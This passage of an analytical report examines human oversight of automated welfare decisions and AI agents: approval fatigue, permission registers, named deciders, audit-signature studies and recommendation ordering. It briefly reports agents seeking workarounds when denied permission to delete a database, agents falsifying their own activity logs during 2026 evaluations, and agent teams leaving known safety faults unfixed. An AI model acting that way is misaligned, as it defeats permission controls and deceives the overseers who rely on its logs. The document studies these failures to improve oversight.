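- **Have fewer checkpoints.** The five deciders take the 150 cases that matter most, and the other 2,850 go through automatically. Nobody has decided those cases individually, and the agency should tell the claimants so.
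- **Decide rules and samples.** A named official decides how the system must treat a whole class of cases, for example by requiring a request for payslips whenever earnings jump in a single month. Deciders then check a random sample of the results.

Even with fewer checkpoints, people can still have a lot of cases to review. Under the UK rules, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision can ask for human intervention. If 2% of those 2,850 claimants did so, the agency would have 57 more cases to examine, which at 12 minutes each would take 11.4 hours, or 38% of the deciders' 30 hours. If triggered cases already filled those 30 hours, the deciders would have no time for these requests.

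Sampling uses the same hours but protects people less directly. Suppose deciders check 20 automatic decisions a day, which takes four hours, and 1% of all automatic decisions are wrong. About 28 people a day receive a wrong decision, but most daily samples contain no errors. Over twenty working days the sample reaches 400 cases and should contain about four errors. That may be enough to reveal a fault in a rule, but by then more than 500 people have received a wrong decision. The official responsible therefore needs the power to reopen similar cases as well as correct the rule.

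If a claimant among the 95% complains, a tribunal or auditor can ask that official why the rule seemed justified, what the samples showed and why it stayed in force. This makes the official accountable for the rule, but the official can't explain a judgement about the claimant's own circumstances, because nobody made one. Deciding the rule also may not count legally as human involvement. The ICO doesn't count the people who build a system, and its reason seems to apply equally to someone who approves a rule before any case arrives. The claimant therefore still needs a way to reach a person.

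When decisions are reversible and the cases are similar, 30 hours are probably better spent setting rules and checking samples than approving 3,000 decisions at 36 seconds each. An official who spends a morning deciding how to treat arrears can prevent errors that a reviewer working at that speed would miss repeatedly.

### Agents that ask too often

The workload is much heavier with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a series of steps using tools such as email, databases and payment software. If an agent took 40 actions on each of the 3,000 claims and asked permission for every one, the five deciders would together receive 120,000 requests a day and have 0.9 seconds for each.

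The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale and recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division. An agent may read low-risk data without approval, but software logs what it does. Medium-risk operations go through automated checks, while external messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments need fresh approval from the resource's owner. The paper treats the right number of prompts as an open research question, since too many lead people to approve mechanically and too few may mean a person is asked only after an irreversible step.

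The best published figures on approval rates come from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approved 93% of prompts in Anthropic's data from that time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

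Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve them too, and a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are rubber-stamping. In Anthropic's experiment, which is better evidence, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

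Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs without interruption. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. But even the early figure is low, and having nothing at risk does not obviously explain why it fell during a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Users can judge a plan as a whole, and asking for changes is a normal response to one, whereas a single command in the middle of a task mostly interrupts them. The comparison isn't controlled, since people may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety, but it suggests that whether people review whole plans or single commands matters at least as much as how carefully they review them.

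Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents causes much of this failure. Users must pursue their own task while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them. Repeated prompts tire them, and long reliance on the agent erodes the skills they need to catch its mistakes, a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The paper also describes a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent, a tired user's quick "yes" rewards whatever produced it, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

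The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. The case for lasting loss of skill relies partly on self-reports and on early research into brain activity during essay writing, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the feedback loop as a possibility. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. That makes the task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but people who are already tired would have to read them, and a better interface wouldn't remove productivity targets.

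Their remedies include limits within which an agent may act without asking, and batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. Batch review suits a draft or a code change, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes software that holds the action for confirmation, works out which later steps depend on it and lets the agent continue with the rest. The reviewer then faces less pressure to approve just to get the work moving again.

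Amazon has publicly argued against having people review every action an AI agent takes. Its cloud division, AWS, warns in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post summarising its submission to a US standards agency, that the volume of approvals may overwhelm reviewers. Approval then becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate" and shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". AWS would keep human approval for high-consequence operations, such as financial transactions and changes to valuable production data. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that reviewers start well, then do an okay job and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

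Amazon sells tools for running agents, so it too has an interest in fewer interruptions. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a series of incidents with its own systems, although the company said that only one directly involved AI tools. Wanting fewer interruptions is compatible with adding these reviews, because an experienced engineer reviewing a proposed change has far more to judge than a user approving one command. Even for the most serious operations, however, AWS describes a process in which the agent recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. Fewer prompts give that person more time for each decision, but the person still has no alternatives to choose from.

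### Deciding once

A person can decide what an agent may do before it starts, instead of approving each action. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an agent as an instruction that keeps running after the person who gave it has moved on, and propose a register of these standing instructions. Each agent gets a named owner, a one-line purpose written by the owner, only the permissions that purpose requires, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They compare this to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited, revocable authority in writing. They also cite a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. They warn that the figure is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

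For the welfare agency, an entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of claims, by name |
| Purpose | Ask claimants for payslips when their claim and wage records disagree |
| Limits | Read claim files and send one standard letter, to at most 200 people a day; no power to change or suspend a payment |
| Stops for a person | The claimant disputes the records, the letter comes back or the file mentions a risk of homelessness |
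| Expiry | Six months after approval |

The row on stopping for a person is an addition to the register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) supports adding it by arguing that people who instruct an agent in advance should set its purposes, its boundaries and the conditions under which it hands control back, such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation, high stakes or signs that the agent is drifting off course.

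Software has to enforce the register, because a written limit is not enough. Brandwine describes agents that lack permission to delete a database and look for another way to get the same result. AWS recommends controls outside the agent that limit which tools and data it can reach. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) would apply the same principle to registration, so that an agent could not run without a documented purpose, risk classification and owner. The log must also be stored where the agent cannot alter it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to OpenAI agents that falsified their own activity logs during evaluations in 2026.

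A standing instruction gives the owner time to consider alternatives, such as a phone call instead of a letter or a lower daily limit. It also gives a tribunal someone to question about the arrangement. But the owner has not considered any particular claimant, and a vague purpose such as "resolve overpayments" could cover almost anything the agent does. Decisions to suspend a payment should therefore still stop for a person under the ordinary trigger.

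Renewal can turn into rubber-stamping too, especially if dozens of agents expire on the same day. AWS suggests giving an agent more autonomy as records show sustained agreement between its recommendations, the human decisions and the actual outcomes. The outcomes are essential because a reviewer who clicks "approve" without looking will agree with the agent almost every time. An owner renewing the payslip agent should ask how many letters went to people whose records were correct, and how many of those people lost money or missed a deadline because of the letters.

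## What a named decider needs, and what naming changes

Once a trigger has stopped a case, an agency can put someone's name on the decision by adding a field to a form. Whether a tribunal could fairly blame that person for a bad decision depends on what the agency gave them to work with.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person overseeing an AI system needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions to reduce its risks. They kept the definitions general because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different powers. The last column of the table applies the four requirements to the benefits agency.

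| Condition | Meaning | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The decider can change the outcome | Whether payments followed the officer's choice after past overrides, and whether officers can refuse to sign without penalty |
| Epistemic access | The decider knows enough about the case, the system and the options | Whether officers can open the wage records that the system used and reach someone who knows how it reads them |
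| Self-control | The decider can choose any available course and carry it out | Whether the rota really leaves 12 minutes a case, and whether a tired officer can stop |
| Fitting intentions | The decider wants to do what the role is for | Whether pay, appraisals or targets depend on how many recommendations an officer approves |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. Intentions, they argue, affect only whether the oversight works. Their example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system when it ranks people of colour highly. This person is fully responsible for the result, but their oversight does more harm than good.

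Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" from causal power, such as a broken stop button or an objection that the organisation ignores by default, but they count real options that are unattractive. This seems too harsh on employees when the employer makes the option unattractive. An officer who would lose a bonus for refusing a recommendation can still refuse, so on this account the officer has causal power and takes the blame for giving in. It is fairer to treat the right to refuse without penalty as part of causal power, as the table does.

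Epistemic access covers more than the system's output. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to be able to interpret the output but does not mention the input. In the benefits example, the system misread one input, a payment of four months' arrears. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that professionals also depend on colleagues and developers for this kind of knowledge, and that a confident score may discourage them from asking. Banks offers this as a theory rather than a measured effect, but an agency can easily act on it by giving officers a contact who knows the software and counting time on the phone with that contact as casework.

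The law barely addresses intentions, apart from penalties that encourage compliance. Conflicting roles can distort even a conscientious person's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must both invite the best candidates to interview and correct unfair rankings. If the only way to correct a ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager's two duties conflict. The benefits officer has the same problem if the agency also sets a monthly savings target.

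### Why a name might make people think harder

Naming the decider lets a tribunal know whom to question. Supporters of naming usually also hope that people who expect to explain a decision will make it more carefully.

Psychologists have tested many times whether accountability improves judgement, with mixed results. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It helps most when people learn, before they make up their minds, that they will have to justify their decision process to an audience whose views they don't know. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock called this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" and said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He added that people need to respect the audience and to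 feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

If the benefits officer knows that the team leader likes to see suspensions, the easiest way to prepare for the team leader's questions is to suspend the payment. An officer who doesn't know what the questioner thinks has to anticipate objections from both sides, which gives them a reason to look for evidence against their own first impression. The officer also needs to know about the review before deciding, because an officer who learns of it afterwards will probably spend the effort defending the decision. Almost none of these requirements are met when software adds the officer's name to the file automatically and the team leader who reads it has well-known preferences.

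What people must answer for also affects how well they decide. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) compared experiments in which people had to answer for how they decided with experiments in which they had to answer for the result. People who answered for their process were less likely to keep investing in a failing project, judged probabilities more accurately and searched for information more thoroughly. This may be because pressure for results raises stress until thinking becomes rigid, or because telling people to get the right answer doesn't help them find it.

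Holding people accountable only for outcomes can also change which cases they take on. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, a benefits officer whose manager counts only wrongful suspensions can avoid them by never suspending anyone. AI adds another distortion, because an officer who follows a wrong recommendation can attribute part of the error to the software but is solely responsible for a mistaken override. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people may stop overriding a system if each override requires a report, which is another reason to require an explanation for every outcome, including agreement.

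Patil and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the laboratory evidence for process accountability. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedure their evaluators preferred. Staff in a real agency usually do know, so they may follow the approved steps without thinking, even if the steps are bad. The experimenters may also have treated the two groups differently. People in the process groups typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests respect, whereas some of those in the outcome groups got only a bonus for correct answers. Accountability for outcomes also improved performance on tasks that required people to judge a case as a whole instead of analysing it piece by piece. Many medical and welfare decisions arguably require this kind of judgement.

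The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. A named officer in an agency that admires its new software might respond the same way.

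### Auditors who had to sign

Researchers have been able to test the effect of naming on working professionals in auditing. An accounting firm checks a company's accounts, and one of its partners leads the work. In many countries, the public long saw only the firm's name. Several governments and regulators then required firms to name the partner, so researchers could compare audits from before and after the change.

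The most encouraging result comes from the United Kingdom, where partners have had to sign audit reports personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) examined the first year of the requirement. Companies reported fewer abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments that can be a sign of managed profits, and were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings threshold. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally gave similar results.

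The United States introduced its own rule in January 2017. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found that several measures of audit quality improved in the first year. They also compared the affected companies with companies that had already identified their audit partners at shareholder meetings, and with companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. Relative to these two groups, eight of nine measures showed no statistically significant change. Chan Li worked on both this study and the British one, so the researchers' general outlook is unlikely to explain the different results.

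Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same American rule, reporting better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the study compared audits with the year before and had no separate control group, so it could have picked up an existing trend. Investors don't seem to have been very interested either. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) reports that early studies found no significant market reaction when the regulator published the names.

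There are a few plausible reasons why the British rule appears to have done more:

- British partners sign the report itself. American partners still sign in the firm's name, and their own names go on a separate form that the firm can file up to 35 days after the report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator. The American audit regulator had originally argued that signing has a psychological effect of its own, and Steven Harris, a member of its board, called the form a compromise.
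- American partners already faced inspections, possible personal sanctions and a greater risk of lawsuits, so a name may have added little to the pressure on them.
- The British rule arrived during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious. Comparing British companies with foreign ones should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

The difference between a signature and a form can't be the whole explanation, because Dutch partners also had to start signing their reports, and Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality in the Netherlands.

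Naming can change behaviour without improving it. Abbott, Boland and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting*, looked at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor expresses doubt that a company will survive. Auditors issued more of them after the American rule, and more of the warnings were false alarms. A false alarm protects the partner from being accused of missing a collapse, but it can hurt the company, because banks may be reluctant to lend to it. Similarly, an officer at the benefits agency might ask every claimant for more documents to avoid later accusations of carelessness, which would delay their claims.

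All these studies concern professionals who already had the training, the authority and access to the books, so they test what naming someone adds when the other conditions are largely in place. It seems to bring a modest improvement at best, with some defensive behaviour and probably higher costs. The studies don't show what happens when an organisation names somebody who lacks those things.

### Ten years of named managers in British finance

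British financial firms have named individuals as responsible on a larger scale since 2016, when the government introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in response to the financial crisis. Firms must get a regulator's approval before appointing someone to a senior management function, and they must record what that person is responsible for. They must also certify each year that staff below that level who could do significant harm are fit and proper for their roles.

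The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in December 2020. Its main findings, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), were that senior people took more responsibility for their actions and that firms and the PRA could hold them to account more easily. About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the survey covered only 120 firms, fewer than a tenth of those concerned. The firms were also describing their own conduct to their regulator, which doesn't encourage candour. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the PRA also found unintended consequences, including a lack of diversity in recruitment.

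Bovens's definition of accountability includes possible sanctions, and the evaluation was less reassuring on this point. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA saw the regime mainly as a tool for supervision and acknowledged that cases against individuals take a long time to bring. The regime could still be effective, because a supervisor who knows which executive runs a failing department can call that executive the same week, which may do more good than a fine five years later.

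The annual certificates have lasted less well. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026), several respondents described the certificate as a formality that added little to what they had already documented. Firms with many certified staff reported thousands of assessments a year. The government now intends to remove certification from primary legislation and let the regulators design a lighter replacement, as part of a plan to halve the regime's regulatory burden. It says individual accountability will remain robust.

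Many of the respondents pay for these assessments and would like to stop, and a small minority argued that certification supports a culture of accountability below the most senior level. Still, a manager who signs hundreds of annual certificates, nearly all of them favourable, is doing much the same job as a person who approves a queue of flagged claims. The government wants to preserve the part of the regime that makes a few named people responsible for defined areas.

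### A name on every consequential decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to extend naming to AI companies and to the banks, hospitals and ministries that use their systems. Under their proposal, an organisation would create a record before it acts on any consequential decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision and, later, what happened. If the decider overrode a warning, their name would appear next to it. The named person would have to be senior enough for the name to matter, and the organisation would have to be unable to erase the record by replacing them.

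They propose a review after any sufficiently serious harm or credible sign that the process had failed. In line with the research on process accountability, reviewers would judge how the decision was made rather than how it turned out. They would ask whether the decider disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A decider who did all this could use the record as a defence if the decision turned out badly.

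Rosenbacke and colleagues, like Bovens, think that an explanation must be able to have consequences. They warn that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". The doctor's signature on Cigna's letter to van Terheyden was close to that, at least until an outside reviewer overturned the denial.

To support the idea, Rosenbacke and colleagues cite surgeons, pilots, auditors and judges, who all sign for what they do and, according to the paper, are no slower for it. The auditing research partly supports this, since Burke and colleagues found shorter delays after naming, but it also suggests that clients pay more. The examples show that naming can work in professions with long training and strong institutions, but not that it would work at an AI company racing its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that none of the theories they draw on establishes that their measures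 will succeed.

### One safety lead among eight coders

One argument for naming a single decider is that responsibility tends to weaken when a group shares it. Psychologists have studied this "diffusion of responsibility" since the 1960s, when experiments on emergencies showed that bystanders are less likely to help if others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether something similar happens among AI agents, and whether putting one agent in charge of safety prevents it.

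In the study's main experiment, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No solution could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. An agent working alone usually favoured patient safety over the budget, but a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, often did not. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

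The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they noticed that it was missing sick patients. These differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. One version told all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw. Another required coders to report concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do but could not edit the files. Neither version reliably closed the gap. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. It raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, though it worked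 better with some models than with others. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, which raised the share by about 32 points.

An AI agent has no career, reputation or tribunal to worry about, so fear of blame can't explain why the safety lead improved the results. The improvement must have come from giving one agent the job and the means to do it. That part of naming could plausibly carry over to people, who also leave gaps between their assigned tasks. The version that made everyone responsible failed, which is a useful warning for committees too. But the result doesn't prove that naming works in general, because any effect that depends on embarrassment, ambition or legal liability needs evidence from humans.

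The result has limits even for AI agents. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's Claude models, and an Anthropic programme funded the work. In a second task, in which agents built a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less clearly.

### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection to naming deciders is that it may give organisations a convenient person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the blame and shields the system and its designers. Amazon describes the same danger when it warns that mass approvals put reviewers in a position to fail.

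The benefits officer at the first screen would be an ideal crumple zone. If a newspaper reports that a claimant lost their home after their benefits were suspended, the agency can produce the log, identify the officer and announce extra training. Adding a signature to that screen would make it easier to shift the blame to the officer.

Blaming people in this position may not even make them more careful. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. People who don't feel they control an outcome have little reason to work harder at it.

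Supporters of naming can answer that people should be blamed only for what they had authority over. Before criticising the officer, a tribunal would ask the agency to show that the officer had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If the agency allowed 36 seconds for a decision that takes 12 minutes, the manager who set the workload should answer for what the officer missed. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk if each meets the conditions, so an officer who had the file open and ignored an obvious jump in wages could share the blame with the manager.

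The tribunal can do this only if the record covers the whole chain of decisions. For the arrears payment, it would need the names of the people who chose the data, assumptions and thresholds, and of the officer who signed the suspension. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want these names on record, so that committees can't obscure who made a decision, and say explicitly that one person should not take the blame for a whole institution's failure.

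This is a good answer in principle, but it relies on the agency to keep honest records about its own managers, and on a tribunal patient enough to look beyond the last person who signed. Even in finance, it is unsettled whether individual and collective responsibility strengthen each other. According to Bvalco's *Note on collective and individual accountability*, the PRA's evaluation recommended seeking further views on the question. A tribunal could at least put the burden of proof on the organisation, as the Amsterdam court did when it expected Uber to show what its reviewers had contributed.

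The right to refuse helps here too. An officer who can't open the file, or has no time to read it, should be able to return the case unsigned with a one-line reason, and the payment should continue in the meantime. The agency then records the refusal under the name of the manager who has to fix the problem. If twenty officers return cases for the same reason and nothing changes, the agency will find it hard to blame the next officer for signing under the same conditions.

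## What the decider sees, and in what order

An officer who has the wage records, twelve minutes to read them and the right to refuse may still read them differently if the screen already shows the recommendation "suspend". The agency could instead hide the recommendation until the officer has answered, or never show it. Researchers have tested all three arrangements, with conflicting results.

### Three ways to open the same file

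In the most common design, the decider sees the AI's recommendation first. The officer opens the arrears case, sees "suspend" with the system's reasons, reads as much of the file as seems necessary and chooses an outcome. The log contains the recommendation and the final decision. If both are "suspend", nobody can tell later whether the officer would have suspended the payment anyway.

Another design requires the decider to record an independent first judgement before seeing the recommendation. The officer reads the file, picks one of the three outcomes and saves it. The system then shows its recommendation, and the officer confirms or changes the answer. The log contains the first judgement, the recommendation and the final decision, each with a time. Requiring a first judgement is a form of what psychologists call cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick, intuitive judgement at the moment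 of decision. Checklists and compulsory pauses are other examples.

An AI system can also give no recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) calls this approach "evaluative AI" and explains it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

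An evaluative screen for the benefits officer would list all three outcomes. Under "suspend", it would show last month's high earnings as evidence in favour and the earlier months of small, steady wages as evidence against. Under "ask for documents", it would show that the file has no payslip. The log could record which options and evidence the officer opened, and the final choice. It could not record an override, because the officer would have no recommendation to depart from. The agency could, however, store the system's own answer without showing it to the officer and later compare it with the officer's choice.

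### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

The usual argument against showing the recommendation first relies heavily on a study of radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

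The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for the moderately experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% for the very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

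The experiment shows that radiologists can be very susceptible to bad advice, but it doesn't show how often a hospital should expect them to be misled. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The problem also isn't limited to AI, since Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

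A system can also mislead deciders by showing no warning. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A system that hides its recommendation until the decider has answered should therefore also hide whether it has raised a warning.

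### Asking for a judgement first

An obvious remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) did much to make this idea influential. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

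On questions where the AI was wrong, participants in these three forcing designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% for those with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so they presumably made people slightly worse at using correct suggestions.

Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of judging before seeing the AI's advice. Forcing also helped mainly participants who enjoy effortful thinking, and an agency can't assume that all its officers do.

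Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested the effect of this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, a fictitious AI system contradicted the testimony. Among participants who judged before seeing its assessment, 66% were accurate, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

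This result compares answers from people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment with answers from people who had, so it is weaker support for judging first than it looks. The judge-first group then had to see the assessment and confirm or modify it. At that step, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 34% for the AI-first group, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31% of the judge-first group and 30% of the AI-first group got all three of the affected cases right after seeing the wrong assessments.

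Few people accepted the wrong assessment. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did, 58 gave the accurate answer, and the other 67 chose "medium". A benefits officer undecided between "continue" and "suspend" might similarly take a middle option and ask for documents. That could be sensible if a payslip would settle the matter, but it delays the case if the file already contains the answer.

### Forty heart sounds

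The most discouraging result for judging first comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Its 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system. The researchers told everyone that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then made it fail in stages. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

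Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing each sound. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. The researchers expected the second group to resist the failing system better.

Judging each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation did not prevent people from ending up with its wrong answers. Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial answers did not decline significantly, so harder recordings can't explain the fall. In the last block, the judge-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%. Each sound had only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one in that block, so every mistake matched the AI's answer, including the 48% made by the judge-first group.

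Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. The judge-first group also became less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were no worse than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

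The study does not establish that judging first does harm. The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the paper reports no separate test of the gap in the last block. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from that of the wrong recommendations. The blocks always came in the same order, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to none within 40 cases. Over a third of the participants (18) were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced physicians, although accounting for experience did not change the conclusions.

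Another 2026 experiment suggests the opposite. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing one, or without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and the trainees who judged first were less susceptible to them. The judge-first procedure also included a neutral review stage, so the order alone may not explain the benefit.

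Two differences between the experiments could help explain their results, though neither experiment tested these explanations. The physicians had heard that their system was excellent and then saw it perform well, whereas the teachers' system gave misleading advice half the time. A teacher can also work out reasons for a first answer and use them to test the recommendation, which is harder for a physician listening to a faint murmur.

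*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of radiology, cites older findings that diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy if doctors receive them before forming a hypothesis, but do little afterwards. Late suggestions may simply have less influence, so doctors are less likely to be misled by wrong ones but also less likely to benefit from right ones. An agency that has officers judge a case before seeing the AI's suggestion should therefore expect them to be somewhat more independent in some settings, but shouldn't promise more accurate decisions.

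### Evidence without an answer

Miller objects that cognitive forcing only delays the machine's recommendation, and that the explanation still concerns the recommended option. An evaluative system would instead help the decider test any option. In Miller's example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The software narrows these to three without ranking them. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, it lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against.

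Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a working version. Their software gives each fact *x* a "weight of evidence" for an option *h*:

woe(*h* | *x*) = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

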